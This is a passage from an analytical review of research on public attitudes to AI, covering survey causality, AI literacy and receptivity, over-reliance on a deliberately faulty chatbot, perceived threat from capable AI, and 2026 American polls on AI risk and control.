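The researchers chose the direction of each arrow before they fitted the model, and the answers can't confirm that choice. A simplified version with three scores shows why. Perceived competence and trust had a correlation of 0.694, and trust and intention had a correlation of 0.700. If competence affected intention only through trust, competence and intention should have a correlation of 0.694 × 0.700, or about 0.49. If instead people who had decided to use AI came to trust it and then to think it competent, the predicted correlation would be the same, because it would be the product of the same two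 numbers. The actual correlation was 0.680, so both explanations are incomplete and fit the data equally badly.

Some of the correlation probably comes from similar wording. One statement about competence was that generative AI "can provide accurate health information", and one about trust was that it "can provide reliable health information", so someone who agrees with the first can hardly reject the second. Past use also matters, since people who already used AI more often had stronger intentions to use it for health questions. Zhu and Ding acknowledge that they measured people's intentions, not their behavior.

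Other surveys have the same limitation, although researchers don't always assume the same direction of cause and effect. Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, surveyed 934 adults and found that those who trusted generative AI more also used it more often and for more purposes. The researchers treat trust as a basis for deciding whether to use AI, but note that people may also use it for convenience or because their employer requires it. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, found a similar link among university students but described frequent use as increasing trust.

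### Following people over time

Surveying the same people repeatedly helps identify causes because it can show what came first. Zhang (2026), in *From “usefulness” to “dependence”*, surveyed 524 Chinese university students four times between June 2024 and December 2025. Students who trusted generative AI more at the start had stronger intentions to keep using it 18 months later (coefficient 0.400).

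However, students who trusted AI at the start probably also intended to keep using it at the start. Zhang measured this early intention but did not adjust for it. Suppose that early trust and early intention had a correlation of 0.70, as in Zhu and Ding's survey, and that early intention had a correlation of 0.57 with intention 18 months later. Early trust would then have a correlation of about 0.40 with later intention (0.70 × 0.57) even if it had no effect at all. A better test would fit

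later intention = a + b × early trust + c × early intention

and check whether b is greater than zero. Even then, something else could have raised both early trust and later intention.

Zhang's students had all used AI before the first survey, but their opinions still changed over the next 18 months. Their ratings of its usefulness fell sharply, levelled off and then recovered. Their trust also fell, but ended higher than it started. Experience may have caused these changes, but chatbots also improved a great deal during that time. Almost all the students were women in the humanities and social sciences, so other people's opinions may have changed differently.

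Shorter studies also suggest that using AI changes what people think of it. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) follows students who learned to use GitHub Copilot, a tool that writes code. After a lecture and a first try, overall trust had risen for 49% of them and fallen for 17%. After longer use, it rose for 39% and fell for 37%. Yet over that longer period, the students became more likely to agree that Copilot's output is as good as what a highly competent person could produce.

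Researchers who used generative AI for *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found that it was more useful but saved less time than they had expected. Using AI can therefore raise a person's opinion of its performance but lower their opinion of its speed.

A change in belief doesn't always change what people plan to do. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) reports that employees of a US state transport department rated the AI assistant Copilot as less useful after trying it, but their intention to use it barely changed. If their opinion of its usefulness determined their intention, it should have fallen too, though a small fall could have gone undetected.

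These are before-and-after comparisons, so other events, such as the lecture on Copilot, may explain part of the change. Experiments that alter a belief directly give better evidence that belief can affect behaviour. Castelo and colleagues, for example, increased people's reliance on a stock-market algorithm by telling them that algorithms can create art and understand emotions. However, that experiment tested one task in one sitting, so it does not show that the same belief would lead someone to take up AI in daily life.

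### People who know less about AI want it more

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it, even though they think it less capable. This suggests that a high opinion of AI's ability is not the main reason people use it.

This result contradicts what most people surveyed expected. Of 301 online respondents, 64% expected people who know more about AI to want it more. All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who know more about it.

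Tully and colleagues measured knowledge with multiple-choice tests instead of asking people how much they thought they knew. In one study, a representative sample of 1,006 Americans took a 25-question test and said whether they would prefer a human or an AI for five tasks, such as designing a business plan or coming up with a funny story. Preference for AI was 0.10 points lower on a seven-point scale for each additional correct answer, or about one point lower for every ten. People who knew less were also more inclined to use AI in a study of 234 students considering a chatbot for their essays, and reported using AI tools more often over the past six months in a study of 401 people.

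In another study, 1,000 people took a 17-question test and also rated their thoughts and feelings about AI on seven-point scales.

| Response | Change with each additional correct answer |
|---|---|
| Readiness to adopt AI | −0.04 |
| Seeing AI as magical | −0.13 |
| Feeling awe | −0.14 |
| Rating AI as capable | +0.07 |
| Fearing its effect on humanity | −0.09 |

People who knew less about AI were more willing to adopt it, although they rated it less capable and feared it more. Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. When a chatbot writes a joke, someone who doesn't know how it works may be amazed, as they would be at a magic show, because joking seems to require a sense of humour. Someone who knows that the chatbot has learned patterns from a huge amount of text is less amazed.

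If that is right, the link should disappear for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, such as calculation. In a further study, 1,006 people each considered one kind of task or the other. Each additional correct answer again went with less preference for AI on tasks that seem to need human qualities (−0.12), but with more preference for it on tasks that don't (+0.08).

Seeing AI as magical may explain only part of the link. In the study of five tasks, it accounted for between −0.01 and −0.03 of the total of −0.10, or roughly 10% to 30%. In the study with the 17-question test, the link was much weaker, and seeing AI as magical and feeling awe could together account for all of it.

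Careless answers could also produce some of this pattern. People who click at random do badly on a knowledge test, and their ratings average out near the middle of the scale. If attentive people mostly want humans to write jokes and AI to do calculations, the random clickers will seem keener on AI for jokes and less keen on it for calculations, which is the reversal Tully and colleagues found. Their attention checks should have caught many of these people, but probably not all. Carelessness is a less likely explanation for their comparison of 27 countries, though that comparison is weak evidence about individuals. In it, countries with twice as much AI expertise were about 6 percentage points less receptive to AI, or about 4 points after adjusting for development.

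A high opinion of AI may still encourage people to use it. When Tully and colleagues accounted for capability ratings and fear, the link between knowing less about AI and wanting it more became stronger. This suggests that knowledgeable people's better opinion of AI, their lower fear, or both had been making them somewhat keener on it. Awe at AI may also encourage use, but people who know a lot about AI feel less awe even though they believe more in its ability. A survey that measured only belief in AI's ability would therefore miss the role of awe.

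Tully and colleagues warn that demystifying AI may reduce its appeal, but they compared people who already knew different amounts about AI and taught nobody anything, so their results don't show that teaching people about AI would put them off. Surveys of trust have produced mixed results. Bouyzourn and Birch found that students who said they understood how language models work trusted ChatGPT less, while Lai and colleagues found more trust among people with higher AI literacy. Trust and willingness to use AI are different responses, so none of these results strictly contradicts the others.

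### When people think little of other people

People can rank AI above humans because they have a low opinion of humans, even if they don't think much of AI. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (*Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, 2025) propose that distrusting other people leads someone to rely on AI instead, and call this "deferred trust". They gave 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia 30 situations and asked whom they would turn to in each: an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a friend or other peer, an adult, or a priest. The situations ranged from finding out when the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge on someone. The students had already rated their trust in each of the five.

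They chose adults most often (35% of choices), followed by AI (28%) and peers (25%). AI's share came mostly from nine situations, mainly factual ones, where they chose it about 74% of the time. In the other 21, they must have chosen it only about 9% of the time.

The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict who would choose AI in three of the situations where AI was the most popular choice. Students who had less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose it. But the model predicted poorly. Given one random student who chose AI and one who didn't, it would score the first higher only 54% to 63% of the time, depending on the situation, compared with 50% by chance. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas call the performance strong because other measures were high. However, their figures imply that about four in five students chose AI in each of these situations,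 so guessing "AI" for everyone would have been right about 80% of the time. The model was right 61% to 71% of the time.

The title also claims more than the design can support. The researchers measured students' distrust of people but didn't manipulate it, so relying on AI could have lowered students' opinion of human advice, or a bad experience at school could have affected both. The students also weren't especially distrustful of people. On average, they trusted adults (3.67) and peers (3.58) more than AI (3.16). A student may ask a chatbot a factual question, such as when the light bulb was invented, without distrusting people.

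Logg and colleagues provide better evidence that people's opinion of the human matters too. Their participants chose the same algorithm more often when the alternative was a stranger's judgment than when it was their own. A low opinion of the human can therefore have some of the same effect as a high opinion of AI. A study of 55 students at one university can't show whether this explains much of the everyday use of chatbots.

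### The same words under two labels

Researchers can also keep the content the same and change only what people believe about its source. Any difference in ratings must then come from that belief.

*Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion* (Zhang and Gosline, 2023) compared advertisements and campaign messages written by professional writers with ones written by ChatGPT. People who didn't know the source rated the AI's work higher. Learning the source narrowed the gap but didn't reverse it, because people rated a text higher when they knew a human expert had written it. Learning that AI had been involved didn't change their ratings. People can therefore prefer what AI produces without believing that AI is superior in general.

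*Influence of Believed AI Involvement on the Perception of Digital Medical Advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments in which 2,280 people read the same medical advice. Those who believed it came from an AI, or from a doctor working with an AI, found it less reliable and less empathetic than those who believed it came from a doctor alone. They were also less willing to follow it, though they were stating intentions about imaginary patients rather than making decisions about their own illnesses.

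In the experiments by Logg and colleagues, by contrast, labelling advice as coming from an algorithm made people follow it more. But the human advisers in those experiments were ordinary participants, not professional writers or doctors, and Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis also found that AI fares worse when the alternative is an expert.

### Following an AI that is wrong

Over-reliance is hard to measure outside a laboratory because researchers often can't tell which advice was wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) avoided this problem by deciding in advance when the AI would make a mistake.

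The study used seven questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people answered without help, while 238 could consult ChatGPT as much as they liked on each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation.

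Participants consulted the AI on just over half of the questions. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was correct and 79.8% if it was wrong. Without AI, people got 45.8% of the questions right. With it, they got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. People with AI were also more confident than people who worked alone, by about 12 points out of 100, although roughly half of the AI's answers were wrong.

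Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", or adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They inferred the lack of scrutiny from participants' answers, which would look the same whether someone read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing or copied the answer without reading.

The figure of 79.8% also exaggerates the AI's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give anyway. The fall in accuracy is a better guide. Having a faulty AI available lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points (45.8 − 31.5), but people consulted it on only 52.8% of those questions. If it had no effect on the questions where they left it alone, its effect where they did consult it was

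14.3 / 0.528 = 27 percentage points

Of every 100 times people consulted the faulty AI, they gave its wrong answer about 80 times, but they lost a correct answer by doing so only about 27 times. In most of the other cases, they would probably have been wrong anyway.

Whether participants relied on the AI too much also depends on how often they could expect it to be right. If it is right on a share q of the questions, the results imply an accuracy of

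31.5 + (71.0 − 31.5) × q

as a percentage. This exceeds the 45.8% that people managed alone once q is above about 0.36. Even an AI that was right half the time raised average accuracy to about 51%. Participants had no reason to suspect that anyone had tampered with the chatbot, and Shaw and Nave themselves write that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. Participants' mistake was not that they used the AI, but that they rarely noticed which of its answers were wrong.

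### What made people more careful

In a second experiment with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per question. Time pressure made them less accurate, with or without AI, but did not clearly change how often they followed the AI. They adopted its wrong answers 72% of the time under time pressure and 75% without that pressure.

Money and feedback had a larger effect. In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right.

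| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the AI's answer when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was faulty | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Answered correctly without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People who received payment and feedback rejected wrong answers about twice as often and followed correct ones slightly more often (92% against 88%). They had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious, but they still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

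The last two rows show that a faulty AI lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points without payment and feedback and by about 19 points with them. Payment and feedback made people much better at answering the questions by themselves, so a faulty AI could turn more correct answers into wrong ones. The increase could be due to chance, partly because each person answered only one question without AI, but there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm.

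Because participants received the payment and the feedback together, the experiment can't show which of them helped. This matters in practice because a bank, for example, could pay its loan officers for accurate decisions but couldn't tell them right away whether a borrower will repay.

### Does a high opinion of AI cause over-reliance?

In all three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. In the first experiment, an increase of one standard deviation in trust multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by about 3.5. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers, perhaps because they could spot the errors more easily.

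The link between trust and reliance could run in either direction, because Shaw and Nave measured trust after participants had answered the questions. People who had relied on the chatbot and felt confident about the results might well report trusting AI more, particularly in the first two experiments, where nobody found out which answers were wrong. The experiments also didn't measure whether participants thought AI was superior to humans, which is different from trusting it.

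Trust in AI can also depend on a task it does badly. Bouyzourn and Birch found that students had little trust in ChatGPT's citations, a known weakness, but that confidence in them was the best single predictor of how much a student trusted ChatGPT overall. The students who trusted it most were therefore often unaware of this weakness.

However, people who rate AI highly don't always depend on it more. In an exploratory analysis, Zhang found that students who considered AI more useful later depended on it less for their academic work. They may have used it more deliberately, for tasks it does well. Researchers could test whether belief in AI's superiority causes over-reliance by telling a random half of participants that the AI outperforms people on these questions, then checking whether that half follows more of its wrong answers.

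## Does a more capable AI seem more threatening?

A bank's loan officers may have better reasons than its customers to dislike a model that predicts defaults accurately. The officers could lose their jobs if it outperforms them. They may also have believed that only a human could judge people, and feel diminished when software does it better.

Psychologists distinguish realistic threats, which are threats to jobs, safety or resources, from identity (or symbolic) threats, which are threats to what people think makes humans distinctive. Either kind could lead people who believe AI is superior to oppose it. But people can also fear an AI because it is bad at its job.

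### Robots that outperform people

In *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and Livingstone (2016) showed people a video of either an android, which closely resembled a person, or a humanoid robot, which had a roughly human shape but an obviously mechanical body. Some participants learned that such robots could outperform humans at various physical and mental tasks, while others learned nothing about how they compared with people.

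Among people who had heard that the robots were superior, those who watched the android found robots more threatening and supported robotics research less than those who watched the humanoid. Among people who had heard nothing about the robots' ability, the type of robot they watched made no clear difference to how threatened they felt.

News of superior ability therefore counted against the android more than against the humanoid. This fits the idea of an identity threat, since a machine that both looks like a person and outperforms people leaves less that is unique to humans. But the comparison doesn't show that ability makes every machine more threatening. People who learn that an obviously mechanical robot outperforms them might think no worse of it, or might find it more useful.

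People may also respond to capable machines by changing their idea of what it means to be human. In *The AI Effect* (2023), Santoro and Monin found that people who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human traits as more essential to being human. A loan officer might likewise decide that kindness to borrowers had always been the important part of her job. She could then accept that an AI model predicts better than she does without feeling outdone.

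### Losing a job to a robot

Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, asked people how they would feel about workers losing their jobs to robots or to other people. According to Workplace Insight (2019), 67% preferred human replacements when judging as outside observers, but only 40% did when their own job was at risk.

Granulo and colleagues attribute the reversal to self-threat, or damage to a person's view of their own worth. Losing a job to a more able colleague invites a painful comparison, but people compare themselves less with machines.

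People saw losing a job to a robot as a greater threat to their finances in the long run than losing it to another person, according to Erasmus University (2019). In a press release from the Technical University of Munich (2019), Fuchs concludes that people who lose jobs to robots need new skills more than they need help with their self-esteem. He also thinks that employee representatives may protest less against automation than against outsourcing.

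A superior machine can hurt a worker's pride less than a superior colleague would and still do more harm to the worker's prospects. The worker could also feel that machines threaten human distinctiveness, because self-threat is about one person's worth, while identity threat, as used here, is about humanity's. In 2019, however, few people had used software that could write an essay or hold a conversation, and a machine that does the work people take pride in may hurt their self-esteem more than a factory robot would.

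### Threats from generative AI

Some recent experiments look at how AI behaves towards its user. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025), participants imagined getting help from either ChatGPT or a colleague with a work task that people were likely to see as part of their identity. In some versions they asked for the help, and in others it came unrequested. The paper concludes that an AI's help can backfire when nobody asked for it, so an AI could become more threatening without becoming more capable.

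*Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (2025) found that people who believed more strongly in human uniqueness were less willing to use generative AI. The paper suggests that these people see creativity and moral reasoning as the last things that set humans apart, and reject AI when it seems to show them. A simpler explanation is that people who think AI could never replace humans may avoid it because they expect it to do the work badly, in which case they are put off by a low opinion of AI's ability rather than a high one. Feelings about dealing with an AI agent mattered more to people's attitudes than the belief in human uniqueness did.

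A high opinion of AI could make people feel both more capable and more threatened. *Perceived generative AI teaching intelligence and pre-service teachers' professional identity* proposes that trainee teachers who consider generative AI good at teaching may feel more able to act as professionals, but also more replaceable. If AI can plan lessons, explain ideas and give feedback, trainees may wonder whether the skills they are learning will still matter.

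Psychology staff in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) answered questions about a similar conflict for *Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals' Adoption*. The study asked how useful and easy to use they found generative AI, whether others approved of it, and whether it threatened their professional identity. The threat helped predict their intention to use AI even after the analysis accounted for the other answers, so staff could find AI both useful and threatening. But it raised the share of variation in intentions that the model explained only from 78.3% to 78.7%. The partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains once the other answers are held constant, has a size of

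√[(0.787 − 0.783) / (1 − 0.783)] = 0.14

Among staff with the same views on AI's usefulness, ease of use and social approval, those who felt more threatened by AI were only slightly less inclined to use it.

"Threat" can also mean something that has little to do with superiority. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 360 Chinese students for *Perceived AI empowerment and threat in relation to university students' dependence*. Students who saw AI as more threatening trusted and depended on it less, while those who felt it made them more capable trusted and depended on it more. But Zhu and colleagues define threat broadly enough to include loss of privacy, academic misconduct and damage to students' own thinking, and they also discuss false information as a source of threat. A student could feel threatened in these ways even by a chatbot much less intelligent than most students.

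### Telling people that AI will surpass them

In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) directly changed people's beliefs about AI's superiority. In a pilot experiment, 331 British adults read one of two accounts of what experts expect from AI. One said that AI would become far more intelligent than the smartest human, perhaps far sooner than people think. The other said that AI could never become smart in the way people are, and that chatbots only repeat words without understanding them.

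A second pilot, with 374 people, used a fictional system called OmegaAI. In one version, experts tested it on a disease and found that it identified a promising vaccine in minutes, work that had taken scientists years. In the other, its suggestions made almost no biological sense and included proteins that don't exist.

| Average rating | AI will never match humans | AI will far surpass humans | OmegaAI fails | OmegaAI succeeds |
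|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence compared with a human (−3 to 3) | −0.78 | 1.78 | −0.76 | 0.87 |
| Morality compared with a human (−3 to 3) | −1.65 | −1.16 | −1.60 | −0.76 |
| Trustworthy (1 to 7) | 3.26 | 3.80 | 3.10 | 4.63 |
| Dangerous (1 to 7) | 4.05 | 5.08 | 4.39 | 4.07 |

People who read that AI would far surpass humans considered it both more trustworthy (d = 0.40) and more dangerous (d = 0.70) than people who read that it never would. With these effect sizes, a random person from the first group would rate AI as more trustworthy than a random person from the second about 61% of the time, and as more dangerous about 69% of the time. A study that measured only one of these ratings would have missed part of the reaction.

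OmegaAI's success made people trust it much more (d = 1.13) but did not make it seem more dangerous. People rated the successful version as slightly less dangerous, but the statistical evidence did not favour a real difference over no difference.

The two pilots can be compared by asking how much the danger rating changed for each point of perceived superiority:

change per point = (difference in danger) / (difference in intelligence compared with a human)

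The ratio is 0.40 (1.03 / 2.56) for AI in general and −0.20 (−0.32 / 1.63) for OmegaAI. If believing that a machine is smarter than a human had a fixed effect on fear, the two ratios should be about the same, but they differ by more than chance can explain. Something besides perceived superiority must have affected the ratings.

Differences between the accounts could explain this. OmegaAI used its intelligence to find a vaccine while scientists checked its work, whereas the account of AI in general described machines overtaking people at everything, with no purpose and nobody in charge. The failed OmegaAI might also have seemed dangerous because it recommended nonsense for a disease. Neither pilot included people who read nothing about AI's intelligence, so it is unclear whether the optimistic account of AI's future increased fear or the pessimistic one reduced it.

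Perceived morality may matter as well. Some philosophers argue that a machine could be highly intelligent and still have almost any goal, good or bad. Myers and Everett found that people tend to resist this idea and expect a more intelligent AI to be more moral. In a third pilot, people rated OmegaAI as more moral after reading that it had suddenly become superintelligent than they had before. But even those who expected AI to far surpass humans in intelligence thought it would be less moral than the average person. People may fear a more capable AI because they expect it to be smarter than humans but less moral, though this explanation is a guess based on the averages.

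### Human-like language

If looking human makes a capable robot more threatening, describing software in human terms might do the same. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 815 Americans. Most read seven or eight pages of fairly neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. Each set of articles had two versions. One used human terms, mentioning, for example, that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them.

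Participants answered questions before and after reading about losing control of AI, its replacement of human workers, safety tests and its effect on society. The choice of words made little or no difference to how their answers changed. However, 97 people who read articles about catastrophic risks from AI changed their views substantially, so the experiment could detect a change. The warnings described AI as both powerful and harmful, and one compared it to nuclear weapons, so it's unclear which idea changed people's minds.

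The null result doesn't contradict the robot experiment, because a few human-sounding verbs are a much weaker cue than a realistic human body, and the articles didn't tell readers that the systems outperformed people. Hou and colleagues also caution that years of exposure to such language could have effects that one session doesn't.

Hou and colleagues asked separately about AI's future ability and people's preference for it, two opinions that other surveys often blur. Participants judged whether human doctors will still be better than AI at managing treatment in 10 to 20 years, or whether AI will be as good or better. They also said whether they would prefer an AI to a human doctor, and answered similar questions about teachers. Hou and colleagues also combined the two opinions into one score, in which a patient who expects AI doctors to be excellent but wants a human could look the same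 as one who expects human doctors to remain better but wants an AI. Because "as good as or better" is a single answer, it doesn't measure belief in AI's superiority alone.

### What the polls of 2026 asked

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of Americans about AI and found more negative than positive views in every one. In a recent Pew Research Center survey, for example, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% more excited than concerned.

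Most of the questions were about risk, control or the companies that make AI, rather than how capable AI is. The table shows results from two September polls. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the one by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the other.

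| Subject | Result | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 64% think AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC |
| Risk | 73% are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac |
| Risk | 53% expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives | Quinnipiac |
| Control | About 80% want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control | AP-NORC |
| Companies | 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies | Quinnipiac |
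| Regulation | 86% support independent safety standards, even if they slow development | Quinnipiac |

None of these questions compares AI with people. The one about human survival comes closest, since an AI would presumably need great power to threaten humanity, but even a mediocre system could be dangerous enough if it controlled weapons. The question was also easy to agree with because it asked about systems that "could potentially" threaten survival. Of those who answered, 35% were only "somewhat" concerned.

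The question about pace is even harder to interpret. People may think AI is developing too quickly because it is overtaking humans or because companies are releasing products that don't work.

Similar poll results on the pace of AI can also reflect different opinions. In February, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). AP-NORC's figure was almost the same, at 64%, but 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three paces. Among Pew's respondents who gave an opinion, about 75% thought the pace was too fast. The two figures therefore can't be used to tell whether opinion changed between February and September.

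Pew's own later survey, of 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October, is a better guide to change. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more of them were worried about AI moving too fast. Negative expectations about its effects on the environment and on schools had risen sharply, with young adults driving the rise. Pew also asked whether AI will cause major harm to humans, and Park's *Appendix* (2026) breaks the answers down by age. All of these questions are again about AI's consequences.

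Many people want AI development to slow down but not end. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American companies should do, 47% of respondents chose to slow down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September poll, also found that Americans would rather slow development than stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but respondents also expressed optimism about scientific advances, which depend on AI being capable.

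More people worry about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. A more capable AI would make both dangers worse, but only the danger from autonomous agents requires people to lose control of the AI.

Control is also a major concern in healthcare. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) report in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* that in June, 60% of adults were uncomfortable with AI being part of diagnosis, treatment and similar tasks, while 30% were comfortable. Yet Americans were generally open to AI doing medical and administrative work if a human reviewed it. People who considered AI incapable of the work would probably want a human to do it, not just review it.

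Some opposition to AI has nothing to do with how it compares with humans. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) describes another AP-NORC poll, which found that people worried about how data centres affect electricity prices, power supplies and water.

### Does belief in superiority drive opposition?

A belief in AI's superiority is probably not the main cause of these worries, because most worried people do not seem to hold it. In July, 33% of Americans told YouGov that AI thinks better than the average person. In September, 73% told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about human survival. Even if everyone in the first group was also in the second, at least 40% of adults were worried without holding that belief, which is at least 55% of the worried (40 out of 73).

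This calculation is approximate because it combines two polls taken two months apart. It also concerns today's AI, while Quinnipiac asked about the future. People who consider current AI stupid may still fear what it will become. So the belief that AI is already superior can't explain most of the concern, but the expectation that it will become superior might.

Party differences seem to count against the idea that people find a more capable AI more threatening. Republicans rate AI more highly than Democrats do and expect more good from it, and fewer of them thought it was developing too quickly in the AP-NORC poll (54%, compared with 76% of Democrats). The pattern is similar for age. Older Americans expected more of AI than young adults did in YouGov's 2025 poll, but Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that young adults are the ones whose concern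 has continued to climb.

But comparing groups can hide the relationship between individuals' opinions. Suppose that in each party, people who think AI is superior are 10 percentage points more likely than others to think it is developing too quickly.

| | Share who think AI is superior | Too fast, among them | Too fast, among others | Too fast, whole party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 30% | 83% | 73% | 76% |
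| Republicans | 40% | 60% | 50% | 54% |

The last column matches the real poll, but the others are invented. In this example, people in both parties who believe AI is superior are more likely to be opposed, yet the party with more believers is less opposed overall. Democrats could be warier for other reasons, such as distrust of how a Republican president is handling AI.

Trends over time are no more conclusive. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of chatbot users who called AI smarter than themselves also rose in Elon University's surveys. These findings do not establish that growing respect for AI produced growing alarm. The Elon increase may be due to a change in the question's format, and neither survey shows that the people who became more impressed were the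 ones who became more worried.

In earlier figures, the Gallup share fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, while YouGov respondents' forecasts of what AI would do better than professionals hardly changed. If belief in AI's superiority caused most of the opposition, those forecasts should have fallen noticeably too.

Experts are another group that doesn't fit the claim well. When Pew asked in 2024, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive impact, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Experts presumably know better than most people what AI can do, but their optimism may have other causes. Many earn their living from AI, and people who feared it may have chosen other careers.

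A proper test needs to ask the same people how capable they think AI is and how they feel about it. In Schepman and Rodway's small survey from 2019, participants who rated AI as more capable than humans had slightly less negative attitudes to it, the opposite of what we would expect if more capable AI seemed more threatening. In the larger American survey of 2018, support for developing machines that outperform humans was closely correlated with expecting a good outcome. People's attitudes seem to depend less on whether they believe such machines are coming than on whether they believe the machines will do harm.

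In four experiments reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), people who considered AI more harmful also tended to want more cautious policies, including bans on some advanced development, with correlations from 0.45 to 0.58. But describing an AI as autonomous made people consider it more harmful without increasing their support for restrictions. Autonomy also differs from superiority, since a system can act by itself and perform badly.

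These results allow a rough estimate of what a belief in future superiority might do to policy opinions. In the first pilot by Myers and Everett, reading that AI would far surpass humans raised perceived danger by 0.70 standard deviations. If danger affected policy views as strongly as the correlations suggest, support for restrictions should rise by

0.70 × 0.45 = 0.32 to 0.70 × 0.58 = 0.41

standard deviations. That would be a small to medium effect. However, it assumes that the correlation is entirely due to perceived harm causing support for restrictions, and the autonomy experiments give reason to doubt this. Distrust of technology companies, for example, could make people both see AI as harmful and want tighter rules. The same text also made people trust AI more, which might reduce their support for restrictions, so the overall effect could be smaller than the estimate or even zero.
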